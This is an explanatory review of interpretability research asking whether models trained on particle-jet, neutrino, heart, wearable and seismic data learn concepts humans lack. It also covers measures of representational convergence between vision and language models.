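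Σ *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ · *θ*ᵢⱼ

Suppose a jet has two particles, each with half the energy, separated by an angle of 0.4. The sum counts the pair in both orders, so the total is 2 · (0.5 · 0.5 · 0.4) = 0.2. If one particle splits into two equal parts that carry on in the same direction, the jet has three particles, but the total is still 0.2, now from four terms of 0.25 · 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.05.

Physicists call an observable infrared and collinear safe if it doesn't change when a particle splits into particles moving in the same direction, or when the jet gains a particle with almost no energy. Safe observables are easier to calculate from theory and less sensitive to detector noise. Komiske and colleagues showed that a weighted sum of energy flow polynomials can approximate any safe observable. Polynomials with bigger diagrams pick up finer structure. For example, the polynomial for three dots joined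 in a triangle is zero unless the jet has particles in at least three different directions.

### Turning a network's advantage into a formula

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, used five million simulated jets, half from W bosons and half from single quarks or gluons. They trained an image network on the calorimeter readings, laid out as a 32 by 32 grid. Given a random jet of each kind, the network scored the W jet higher 95.31% of the time. A smaller network that received only six standard observables did so 95.04% of the time. The gap is small but about nine times its uncertainty, so the image network was using information missing from the six observables.

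To find out what, the researchers put together 7,545 candidate formulas. They started with 509 diagrams and made variants by raising the energy shares and angles to different powers. The search then went like this:

1. Take millions of pairs, each with one W jet and one ordinary jet.
2. Keep only the pairs that the image network and the six-observable network rank in opposite orders, which is about 3% of them.
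3. For each candidate formula, count how often it ranks these disputed pairs the same way as the image network.
4. Add the formula that agrees most often to the six observables, and train a new network on all seven.

The winning formula agreed with the image network on 62% of the disputed pairs. It adds up, over every choice of four particles *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

*z*ₐ² · *z*_b² · *z*_c² · *z*_d² · √(*θ*_ab · *θ*_bc · *θ*_ac · *θ*_ad)

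With this seventh observable, the small network scored 95.28%, which closed the gap to within the uncertainty.

The formula has a fairly clear physical meaning. Its diagram is a triangle with one extra dot attached, so the formula equals zero unless the jet has at least three directions, and it measures departures from a two-prong shape. Squaring the energy shares gives more weight to energetic particles, and taking the square root of the angles makes the formula more sensitive to fine detail. Eight of the ten best candidates had these properties. Squaring also makes the formula unsafe. In the two-particle example, the total with squared shares falls from 0.05 to 0.025 when one particle splits. Physicists had paid attention to only one observable with squared shares, which ignores angles and came 5,610th in the search.

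This is the clearest case so far of researchers turning something a network had learned into a quantity people can write down and use. But although adding the formula made the small network about as accurate as the image network, it didn't make the two agree more often. They agreed on 97.1% of all pairs both before and after. The number of particles, which physicists have used for years, came third in the search and could have closed most of the gap between the networks' scores, since it raised the small network's score to 95.25%.

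The new formula also came from a list that people had written using energies and angles. By the definition used here, it is probably an overlooked human concept rather than a non-human one, and it may not be a full concept yet. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), who studied another tagger in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, write that the detailed meaning of individual energy flow polynomials is "not yet associated with clear semantic concepts". A physicist can calculate the four-particle formula for any jet without knowing much about what jets with a high value have in common.

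A second search suggests that the network was needed to find the formula, even though the formula was already on the list. Faucett and colleagues started again with only a jet's mass and its momentum across the beam, and added one formula at a time. When they chose formulas by agreement with the image network, seven were enough to match its accuracy. When they chose formulas by how well each one ranked the pairs that the current set got wrong, accuracy never rose above about 95.1%. Some W jets look just like ordinary ones, so even the best possible classifier would get some pairs wrong, but the second method still selects formulas to fix those errors. Using the network as a guide let the researchers concentrate on pairs where improvement was possible.

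### Erasing the known observables

Newer taggers take a list of particles instead of a grid of cells. One of the most widely used is the Particle Transformer. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small version to recognise top quarks, which decay into three prongs. Its representation encoded two-prong observables more clearly than three-prong ones. This is probably because the model had learned to look for the W boson that a decaying top quark produces, a strategy physicists would recognise.

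Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, asked how much of a full-sized model's skill depends on things physicists already know. (QCD is the theory of the force that holds quarks together.) Their model sorts simulated jets into ten types using the particles' energies and momenta, with no labels for what kind each particle is. They listed 108 known observables: 101 energy flow polynomials and seven others, including mass, width and the number of particles.

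They then used concept erasure, which removes chosen information from a model's activations while changing them as little as possible. The method finds every direction in the activations that correlates with the observables, then subtracts that part. Afterwards the activations have no correlation with any of the 108 observables, so a linear probe can do no better than guess the average. The rest of the model runs as usual on the edited activations.

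Removing anything from a model might harm it, so the researchers needed null controls, versions of the test without the supposed cause. The eraser had removed 17 of 128 dimensions, so they removed 17 random dimensions instead and repeated this 999 times. For the opposite check, they erased the jet's type, which should leave the model guessing.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.746 |
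| Random dimensions erased (average) | 0.699 |
| Known observables erased | 0.413 |
| Jet type erased | 0.094 |
| Separate classifier given only the known observables | 0.600 |

The model clearly relies on known observables, since erasing them did about seven times as much damage as erasing random dimensions. Guessing among ten equally common types accounts for 0.1 of the remaining 0.413 accuracy. The rest is an upper bound on what the model can do with unknown observables, because the erasure is only linear and can leave behind nonlinear information about known ones. Suppose three jets have masses of 60, 80 and 100 GeV. Their distances from the W boson's mass are roughly 20, 0 and 20, which are uncorrelated with mass. If the model stores that distance separately, erasing mass leaves it intact, and the model can still pick out the W jet. After the erasure, the model recognised W and Z jets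 about as well as it did after random erasures. This fits the explanation, though Neeraj and Sarkar did not test it.

The last row of the table gives another bound. A network trained from scratch on the 108 observables reached 0.600, which is 0.146 below the Particle Transformer. The true gap is probably smaller, because the network was still improving when the researchers doubled its training data from 100,000 to 200,000 jets. The rest of the gap could come from familiar quantities that weren't on the list.

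One such quantity was hidden in the inputs. The simulation gives each particle a realistic mass, and anyone who knows a particle's energy *E* and momentum *p* can work out its mass *m* from

*m*² = *E*² − *p*²

In units where the speed of light is 1, a pion and a kaon, two common particles in jets, might both have a momentum of 1 GeV. The pion's energy is then about 1.01 GeV and the heavier kaon's about 1.12 GeV, so the model can tell them apart without labels. The researchers found latents that responded mainly to muons, heavier relatives of the electron, even though the input doesn't label muons. Someone who didn't know about the masses might have taken these latents for a discovery.

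When the researchers set every particle's mass to zero, accuracy fell by 0.106. This drop can't simply be subtracted from the gap of 0.146, because the model wasn't trained on such jets and the change itself may have caused errors. But the separate classifier fell furthest behind on jets in which a Higgs boson decays into bottom quarks, and accuracy on those jets also fell most when the researchers erased only the muons' masses, or only the difference between pions and heavier particles. So hidden masses probably explain part of the gap, and those masses distinguish particles for which humans already have concepts, such as "kaon" and "muon". Neeraj and Sarkar conclude that whether the model uses anything beyond known observables "remains open".

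### Why no single latent passed

Neeraj and Sarkar also fitted sparse autoencoders to the model and to two null controls. One control was an untrained copy of the model with random weights. The other used the real activations after shuffling each dimension separately, which destroys any pattern across dimensions. A latent had to pass three tests. Removing it had to change the model's output more than removing comparable random directions or control latents did. It also had to match a known observable better than latents from the controls did, and it had to appear again when the researchers trained another autoencoder.

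At the last layer before the model pools its particles into one summary of the jet, 7.5% of the latents passed the first test, compared with less than 0.4% in either control. The second test was passed by 14.8%, compared with 4.1% for the shuffled activations and almost zero for the untrained copy. Training had therefore put physics into the representation. But when the researchers corrected for having tested 12,211 latents, none passed all three tests. Latents failed the third test most often, and five times as much training data barely helped.

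Results were better for groups of latents than for individual ones. Removing all the latents that matched jet mass lowered accuracy by 0.039 to 0.091 in every autoencoder tested, far more than removing equally active random groups. The groups from different training runs shared few individual latents but covered overlapping parts of the representation. So the model seems to store information about jet mass in a region of its activations that each autoencoder divides up differently.

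This is a reason for caution when looking for a non-human concept in a single unnamed latent. It is weaker evidence about whether the Particle Transformer has such concepts, because only latents that matched something already known could pass the second test, as in most searches of genome models.

Another experiment suggests that the model's version of a familiar quantity can differ from the physicists'. The researchers split the most energetic particle in each jet into two that travelled in exactly the same direction. This barely changed the jet's mass, but the mass that a linear probe read from the model shifted by 6.6% of its normal spread, over 400 times as much as the actual mass. Adding one particle to a jet shifts its particle count by the same fraction of the count's normal spread. The model's "mass" therefore seems to depend partly on the number of particles, although a researcher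 who ran only the probe would have labelled it "jet mass". This is probably better described as a flawed copy of a human concept than as a new one, because the split changed the model's answer for 7.3% of jets and made it slightly less accurate.

### Flashes in Antarctic ice

IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole, detects particles that usually pass straight through the Earth. It consists of light sensors frozen into a cubic kilometre of ice. When a neutrino hits an atom there, it can produce charged particles that move faster than light does in ice, and these give off a faint glow called Cherenkov light. The sensors record the time and strength of each pulse of light, and physicists use the pattern to work out where the neutrino came from.

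Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. PolarBERT's developers first trained it to predict hidden sensors and the total amount of light in simulated IceCube events, then trained it further to predict the neutrino's direction. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, which a small network called the direction head converts into a direction.

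The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on these summaries. Most of the latents matched nothing they tested for, but a few passed strict checks. The best one responded to bright events with few isolated pulses, which are often noise. It separated these from dim, noisy events 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar latents appeared in all four autoencoders they trained, though one of the four failed some of the checks.

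The direction head hardly used this information. Removing the bright-clean latent increased the average error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents. For scale, replacing the whole summary with an average one moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Removing 194 latents that tended to be more active in cleaner events also made no real difference. Removing one latent loosely linked to brightness did add 15 degrees of error for bright, clean events. But increasing its activation also made the predictions worse, so the head wasn't simply using it as a measure of the amount of light.

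Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same summaries to predict the direction head's error. This head did rely on the bright-clean latent. Without it, the predicted error (plus one degree) rose by about 36% on average. The direction head's median error was 51.3 degrees over all events, 20.2 degrees for the brightest 20%, and 3.2 degrees for the 20% with the lowest predicted error.

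So a feature can remain unused in a representation until it is used for another task. Such reuse is part of what separates a concept from a category, although here the researchers had to train the part that reused the feature. "Bright and clean" is also a human idea, so the direction head's method is a more promising place to look for something unfamiliar.

### Is an unnamed axis a concept?

To find out what the direction head does respond to, the researchers calculated how its answer changes when each of the 256 numbers changes slightly. For one event, these rates of change form a table *J* with three rows, for the three coordinates of the predicted direction, and 256 columns. They combined the tables from 8,000 events into

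*M* = average of *J*ᵀ*J*

A standard calculation on *M* then finds the axis, or mixture of the 256 numbers, along which a small change has the largest average squared effect. Repeating this on separate events gave nearly the same axis, 5.6 degrees from the original, whereas two random axes would be about 90 degrees apart. The original axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity on those events.

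The axis didn't match anything the researchers had a name for. No validated latent scored above 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The axis also didn't line up with linear probes for total light, noise, the neutrino's angle from the vertical or the size of the error. When the researchers moved summaries along the most sensitive directions, the neutrino's predicted direction changed, but the amount and kind of change varied from event to event.

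The unnamed axis is stable and affects the output, as a non-human concept might, but it accounted for 0% of the sensitivity for the median event and 14.9% on average. It can still account for 98% of the total sensitivity because a few events are far more sensitive than the rest. For example, if nine events each have a sensitivity of 1 in directions unrelated to the axis, and a tenth has a sensitivity of 1,000 along it, the axis accounts for 1,000/1,009 of the total, or 99%, but for 0% of the median event's sensitivity and 10% on average.

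So a minority of events are unusually sensitive along this axis, and most predictions don't depend on it locally. This may be because the head first computes an arrow and then scales it to a fixed length. If so, a tiny change could reverse a very short arrow, and the events with the shortest arrows would dominate the total sensitivity. The axis might then mostly reflect how the head fails when it has little information. The second head's main axis is more widely shared. It accounted for 78% of that head's total sensitivity and 77% of the median event's, and it lined up best with the probe for the size of the error.

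The lack of a name is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared the axis with only a handful of quantities and latents. A short combination of other familiar quantities might describe it well. About two-thirds of it (0.62² + 0.52² ≈ 0.65) lies along the two directions in which the summaries vary most, so it may combine several common differences between events. Vent and colleagues found a similar case in their tagger, which separates quark jets from gluon jets. Five axes matched the tagger's full accuracy. The first three corresponded to the number of particles, the jet's width and how its energy was shared out, but the fourth matched no single observable. Vent and colleagues suggest that such axes may combine several physical effects.

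Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish between understanding how a model works and connecting it to what scientists know. Researchers have done only the first with PolarBERT's axis. They can calculate it exactly and measure its effects, but they can't say what it has to do with neutrinos, so for now it is an unexplained feature rather than a category or a concept.

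Researchers could learn more about the axis with fairly little effort. They could check whether the events for which it matters most share a physical feature, such as a track that clips the edge of the detector. They could also test the axis in much the same way as an unnamed latent from a hyperspectral model. They would first retrain PolarBERT from scratch to see whether the axis reappears, since so far it has been stable only across different events in one model. For the new task, they could train a fresh head to estimate the neutrino's energy from only an event's position along the axis.

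## Models trained on wearable, heart and seismic sensors

PolarBERT's most sensitive axis may have no name simply because hardly anyone has looked for one. Neural networks can also predict a person's age and sex from heart traces, which cardiologists can't do. Nobody has fully explained how, even though doctors have studied these traces since the early 1900s. In a laboratory experiment on earthquakes, by contrast, researchers could name the useful signal almost at once.

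The raw data are measurements that change over time. An accelerometer in a watch measures the wrist's acceleration in three directions. A pulse-light sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes with each heartbeat as blood fills the vessels. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin, and a seismometer records the motion of the ground. People can feel a jolt, a pulse or a strong earthquake, but not the voltage of their own heart.

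### Learning to fill gaps

Most models of body signals, like some hyperspectral models, learn without labels by filling in hidden stretches of the recording. *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026) calls this "a de facto standard". Suppose a watch recorded someone's morning run. The training program hides the heart rate from 7:00 to 7:30, and the model estimates it from step count, skin temperature, and the heart rate before and after. To do this well, the model must encode something about how heart rate depends on exercise, sleep and the person wearing the watch.

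Watch recordings also have real gaps, for example while the watch is charging. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) used the same placeholder for real and artificial gaps so that its model could learn from incomplete days. The main alternative is contrastive training, which rewards a model for giving similar representations to inputs that should count as the same, such as two recordings of one person.

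Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, trained Google's SensorFM to fill in hidden stretches of data from five million people. They give the total amount of data as two billion hours in one place and over a trillion minutes, about eight times as much, in another. They then froze the model and trained linear predictors on its representation for 35 tasks, such as estimating insulin resistance or detecting depression. These predictors did better than models trained on hand-designed features in 34 tasks, and better than predictions from demographic facts such as age in 24 of the 30 tasks where the team compared the two.

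Less is known about what SensorFM computes. A single direction accounts for about 40% of the variation in its representation. Narayanswamy and colleagues call this direction a "super-feature" but don't say what it measures, and it could be something ordinary, such as how active a person is. They also found that the predictors for insulin resistance and depression relied on similar parts of the representation. This overlap might reflect an unfamiliar category that includes both conditions, but inactivity could also explain it.

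SensorFM is a poor place to look for non-human concepts, because human concepts shape its input. To save battery and storage, the watches keep only 34 summary numbers a minute, including steps, heart rate and time spent in each stage of sleep. The model never receives the differences between individual heartbeats or movements that last less than a second. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's behavioural model, which relies even more on human concepts because it learns from behavioural signals that wearables have already derived from their sensors. Adding it to a model trained on light-based pulse signals improved predictions in most health tasks, so summaries that people designed can add to what a model learns from a lower-level signal.

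### A signal in the noise of a laboratory fault

*Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes* (Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues, 2017) describes work with an artificial fault, in which a machine pushes a block between two layers of crushed material. The block creeps, sticks and suddenly slips hundreds of times in one experiment, while a sensor records the sound. Researchers already knew that small cracks and snaps become more frequent just before a slip, but had dismissed the faint sound earlier in the cycle as noise.

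The team wanted to predict the time left until the next slip from a short window of sound, without any information about what came before it. They did it in three steps:

1. Cut the recording into windows and calculate about 100 statistics for each, such as its average and its variance.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about the statistics, such as whether the variance is above some value.
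3. Test the forest on slips that were not in its training data.

The predictions explained 89% of the variation in the time remaining before the next slip, compared with 30% for a model based only on how regularly the slips occurred. The random forest predicted well throughout the cycle, even long before a slip, and remained accurate when the team changed the load on the fault.

Early in the cycle, the most useful statistic was the variance,

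variance = average of (reading − mean)²

The variance of the readings 1, −1, 1 and −1 is 1, while that of 2, −2, 2 and −2 is 4. The sound's variance rises as the fault approaches failure, which means the fault gets louder. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues think the sound comes from grains grinding together as the block creeps. Closer to the slip, statistics that respond to rare, loud spikes also became useful, which fits the known cracks and snaps. *Estimating the Physical State of a Laboratory Slow Slipping Fault* (2018), a follow-up by the same team, found much the same with slower slips. The most informative features were again the sound's power, which is closely related to its variance, and statistics of the same family.

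The researchers discovered that an old quantity carried information nobody had expected. But their method made a simple answer likely, because the forest, like the search for jet formulas, was limited to statistics that people had already defined. A network trained on the raw sound might have predicted just as well using a feature that was much harder to name. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to real faults, which move thousands of times more slowly.

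### Sorting earthquakes without labels

Clustering is more open-ended, because the researcher doesn't tell the program what to predict. In *An Unsupervised Machine Learning Approach for Ground-Motion Spectra Clustering and Selection*, Bond, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress earthquake spectra, which describe how strongly the ground shook at each frequency, into a few latent features. Engineers can combine these features with traditional measures of intensity, cluster the records, and pick a small representative set for their calculations. The method did very well against a standard analysis of seismic hazard. This is good evidence that the clusters are useful for picking records, but they may not correspond to kinds of earthquake that anyone could describe.

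*Animal inspired Application of a Variant of Mel Spectrogram* (2021) lists uses of unsupervised learning on seismic data, including separating local earthquakes from distant ones. Seismologists already make that distinction, and a program can find it easily because high frequencies fade faster than low ones as the waves travel. A cluster that didn't match the earthquake's distance, its size or the type of soil under the seismometer would be more interesting.

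### Age and sex in a heart trace

In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019) trained one network to estimate age and another to identify sex from the raw voltages of ten-second ECGs, rather than from statistics calculated from them. They trained the networks on almost 500,000 patients and tested them on 275,056 others. The age estimates were off by 6.9 years on average. The sex network was right 90.4% of the time. Given one ECG from a man and one from a woman, it rated the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Networks can also identify sex from photographs of the retina.

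These patients included sick people as well as healthy ones, so the networks could pick up signs of disease, which seem to have affected the age estimates. In a sample of 100 patients whom the team followed for decades, those with an estimate more than seven years above their real age were more likely to have high blood pressure or heart disease. One man received a 16-year-old's heart in a transplant at 54, but his estimated age fell only to 50. If that case is typical, the network responds to much more than the age of the heart muscle.

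ECGs that look normal also contain hidden information. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* describes models trained on 29,408 normal ECGs from people aged up to 21. Their score for telling the sexes apart ranged from 61% in younger children to 96% in teenagers and young adults, compared with 50% for guessing. *Application of artificial intelligence to the electrocardiogram*, a review, covers neural networks that detect atrial fibrillation from an ECG recorded while the heart is beating normally. In this disorder, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly. It often comes and goes, so an ECG recorded between episodes may look normal to a doctor.

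No one has found a short description, like "the fault gets louder", of what the network uses in any of these cases. There are three likely explanations, and more than one may be true. The network may add up many weak cues, rely on a confound (something that happens to go along with the answer), or have a concept that cardiologists lack.

### Many weak cues

Attia's team tried five standard ECG measurements separately as guides to sex. The best was the duration of the main spike of the heartbeat, which scored 0.683, where guessing scores 0.5 and the network scored 0.97. This seems to leave a lot unexplained, but weak cues add up quickly. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex, and the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then

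score = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A score of 0.683 requires a *d* of about 0.67, and a score of 0.97 requires about 2.66. Combining *n* independent cues of equal quality multiplies *d* by √*n*, so the number needed is

(2.66 / 0.67)² ≈ 16

Sixteen unimpressive cues could therefore match the network, and a doctor would struggle to weigh them all by eye.

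Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, tested how well familiar measurements could predict the original networks' answers. They trained a second model whose only inputs were 245 measurements that an ECG system calculates automatically, such as the height, width and area of each wave. It explained 70% of the variation in the age network's answers and 69% in the sex network's. A model limited to a weighted sum of the measurements explained 57% and 49%, so the networks probably also combine familiar quantities in more complicated ways.

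The age network even learned to encode heart rate, which has almost no relation to age among these patients. A linear probe explained 84% of the variation in the interval between beats. The network may use heart rate to interpret other features of the trace, since some other intervals get shorter when the heart beats faster.

At least part of the remaining 30% or so has ordinary explanations. The 245 measurements came from one averaged heartbeat per trace, which leaves out variation between beats, a feature doctors already have a name for. Some of the remainder must also be the networks' mistakes. If a burst of interference makes a network add ten years to someone's age, no measurement of the heart should be able to predict that error. Attia, Lerman and Friedman conclude that the networks use novel features, but they also mention imprecise definitions and false associations as possible reasons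 for the shortfall. They could narrow down the reasons by checking whether the unexplained part of the age network's answer helps to predict a patient's real age. If it doesn't, there is no need for a new concept to explain that part.

Weak cues may not be enough by themselves, though. None of the 245 measurements scored above 0.68 at identifying sex. Many also overlap heavily, with 14 combinations accounting for 90% of their variation, so there may not be 16 independent cues as good as the best one.

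### Confounds

A network might also recognise a hospital's equipment or habits instead of anything about the patient. In an abstract for the Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society, Kim, Kwon and colleagues tested one age-estimating network on four sets of ECGs. The correlation between estimated and real age ranged from 0.53 to 0.83. The lowest figure came from UK Biobank, which recruited only middle-aged and older people. A narrow range of ages lowers a correlation even if the typical error stays the same, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean the network had learned something peculiar to its training data. Their network for predicting sex, trained on American ECGs, scored 0.92 on British data and 0.89 on Brazilian data, so it can't depend mainly on one hospital's equipment or habits.

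The same confound could also be present at different hospitals. Breast tissue affects where staff place the chest electrodes and how much voltage reaches them, which might help a network identify women at any of them. In the study of young people, the models improved greatly around puberty, which fits this explanation and an effect of sex hormones on the heart equally well. Comparing boys and girls of the same age at different stages of puberty, with careful measurements of the chest and electrode positions, could help separate the two explanations.

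Hidden atrial fibrillation has a more obvious confound, age. The disorder is much more common in older people, and networks can estimate age from an ECG. Kim and colleagues also found that the gap between a person's real age and their ECG-estimated age was associated with the risk of atrial fibrillation. A network trained to find the disorder might therefore rely partly on signs of ageing. It might also detect lasting changes in the upper chambers of the heart, which would be more useful to a doctor.

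### A missing concept

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that are missing from the list of 245. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) trained one with 8,192 latents on an ECG foundation model. One latent responded to single early, misshapen beats but not to the normal beats around them. Another responded to the long pauses between beats in a slow heart. The researchers had a language model describe 1,000 latents from the shape of the trace where each was active. The language model then used each description to predict the latent's activity on new traces. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65, and only 2% of the descriptions failed completely.

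This is a better test than matching latents to a list of diagnoses, because a description can refer to a shape that has no medical name. But the 1,000 latents came from 2,991 that had passed a filter. The filter removed latents that were never active and about 3,500 others that were rarely active, nearly constant, weak, or spread across many of the ECG's twelve channels. A doctor would be likely to miss a pattern spread thinly over twelve channels, so the filter may have removed the best candidates for an unfamiliar concept along with a lot of noise.

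Individual latents are unreliable here, as in the Particle Transformer. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) compared six heart models. When autoencoders were trained on the same model from different random starts, their best-matching latents had an average similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 means identical. The regions of the representation that the latents covered overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that the autoencoders capture much the same information and divide it up differently.

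The most promising lead is a latent for age. When Duan and colleagues switched off the latent that contributed most to a prediction of age, the prediction fell steadily, while switching off a random latent had no effect. This suggests that a noticeable part of the model's information about age passes through one latent, though that latent could still be a sum of weak cues. Researchers could test this by varying the 245 familiar measurements in simulated heartbeats. If those changes accounted for everything the latent does, weak cues would be the right explanation. If the latent also responded to a repeatable shape that none of the measurements capture, that shape would be a new feature for cardiologists to name.

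## Do models with different sensors come to agree?

Researchers can compare models with each other instead of trying to name what one heart model has learned. Suppose one model learns from patients' heart voltages and another from doctors' notes on the same patients. If both represent the same patients as similar, the voltage model probably groups people much as doctors do. If models with very different sensors always came to group things alike as they improved, we would have little reason to expect any of them to form non-human concepts.

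### Two predictions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that capable models are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and objectives. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who know the world only from shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the world that produced both. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, bigger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

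They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world, in which every event gives each sensor its own distinct reading. A model learns to tell pairs of readings from nearby moments apart from pairs taken at random. The best representation for this task makes the similarity between readings *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*)) ]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the chance that a nearby pair consists of *a* and *b*. If every event has its own picture and its own sound, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sounds do. A camera model and a microphone model therefore arrive at the same similarities.

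An unfamiliar sensor can break the one-to-one assumption. Suppose two kinds of flower look identical to a camera but differ in ultraviolet, and bees mostly visit the first kind. Each flower makes up 10% of readings, and so do bees. The first flower occurs with a bee in 4% of nearby pairs and the second in 1%. The ratio inside the logarithm is then

first flower: 0.04 / (0.1 · 0.1) = 4

second flower: 0.01 / (0.1 · 0.1) = 1

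both, to the camera: 0.05 / (0.2 · 0.1) = 2.5

The ultraviolet model learns that one flower is associated with bees and the other is not. The camera model represents both as a single flower that appears with bees moderately often, and no amount of training on the same pictures would separate them.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects the Platonic hypothesis, also identifies this assumption. Huh and colleagues accept that models with fundamentally different information can't fully converge, and suggest that the information two sensors share limits how far their models can agree. They also restrict their argument to models that do well at many tasks. They say a narrow system, such as one that predicts protein structure, might share little with others.

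Bosch and colleagues instead propose the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, that two systems agree to the extent that they developed under the same constraints, such as similar sensors, data and objectives. The models in most comparisons share a human-centred umwelt, because people took the photographs, named the objects and chose the tasks. A model with unfamiliar sensors could perform just as well and still belong to a different cluster of models with similar representations. Bosch and colleagues cite differences between animal species in support, but accept that some representations may be universal. For example, echoes, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle.

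Both sides expect a model with unfamiliar sensors to agree only partly with other models. They disagree about what happens when two sensors carry much the same information. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the remaining differences will shrink as models improve, and Bosch and colleagues take it to imply that those differences are errors specific to each model. The umwelt hypothesis predicts that some differences will last and be systematic, so that models with the same constraints share them.

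### Counting shared neighbours

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Researchers can measure it even if the systems share no sensors, as long as both receive data about the same objects.

Suppose one model has photographs of ten plants and another has sonar echoes from the same ten. For plant 1, the photograph model's three nearest neighbours (the plants with the most similar representations) are {2, 5, 7}. The echo model's are {2, 7, 9}. The two sets share plants 2 and 7, so the score for plant 1 is 2/3. The average over all ten plants is the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

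Two unrelated models would also share some neighbours by luck. With *k* neighbours and *n* objects, the expected score is

*k* / (*n* − 1)

which is 3/9, or about 0.33, for the ten plants. A score of 2/3 is therefore less impressive than it seems.

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They measured agreement using each item's ten nearest neighbours, for which the chance score is about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

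Huh and colleagues also looked at colour. Language models that learn only from text arrange colour words much as people arrange the colours they see, and a simple model of which colours occur together in photographs gives a similar layout. This fits the Platonic hypothesis because a text model has no light sensor, but it fits the umwelt hypothesis equally well because people wrote the text and took the photographs. Huh and colleagues mention that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could push models towards human-like representations.

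### Why wide networks seem to agree

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is global, meaning that it compares the two models' similarities for every pair of objects, near or far. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that CKA gives higher scores to wider networks, which use more numbers to represent each object, even when the networks have nothing in common.

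With thousands of activations and only a thousand objects, some activations in one network will rise and fall with some in the other by luck. CKA adds up all these small coincidences. If both networks produce pure noise with *d* activations per object, the usual version of the score comes to about

*d* / (*n* + *d*)

For 1,024 objects, that is 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real activations are not independent noise, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. Bigger models tend to be wider, so they could seem to converge just because of their width. The neighbour score largely avoids this because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

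Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling:

1. Calculate the score with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a caption about a frog, and calculate the score again. Any agreement is now due to chance. If the original score was the best over all layers, this one must be too.
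3. Repeat many times and find the threshold *t* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (score − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

A raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Other global measures also lost most of their trend. The team concludes that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which things are neighbours, but not in distances or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

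Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why this might happen. In their account, a representation is a sum of a few attributes, and each model gives the attributes different weights. A wolf and a fox share so many attributes that almost any weighting puts them close together. Whether a wolf is closer to a canoe or a violin depends mostly on the weights. In support, they found that sparse autoencoder latents often agreed better across models than raw activations. Agreement was also higher for common words than for rare ones, probably because models learn rare words less precisely. But their account assumes that all the models have the same list of attributes, and a model with unfamiliar sensors may not.

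### Pictures and captions on a larger scale

With only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a sports car may have no close match. Both models might then pick the same picture only because it is the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. With that many, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

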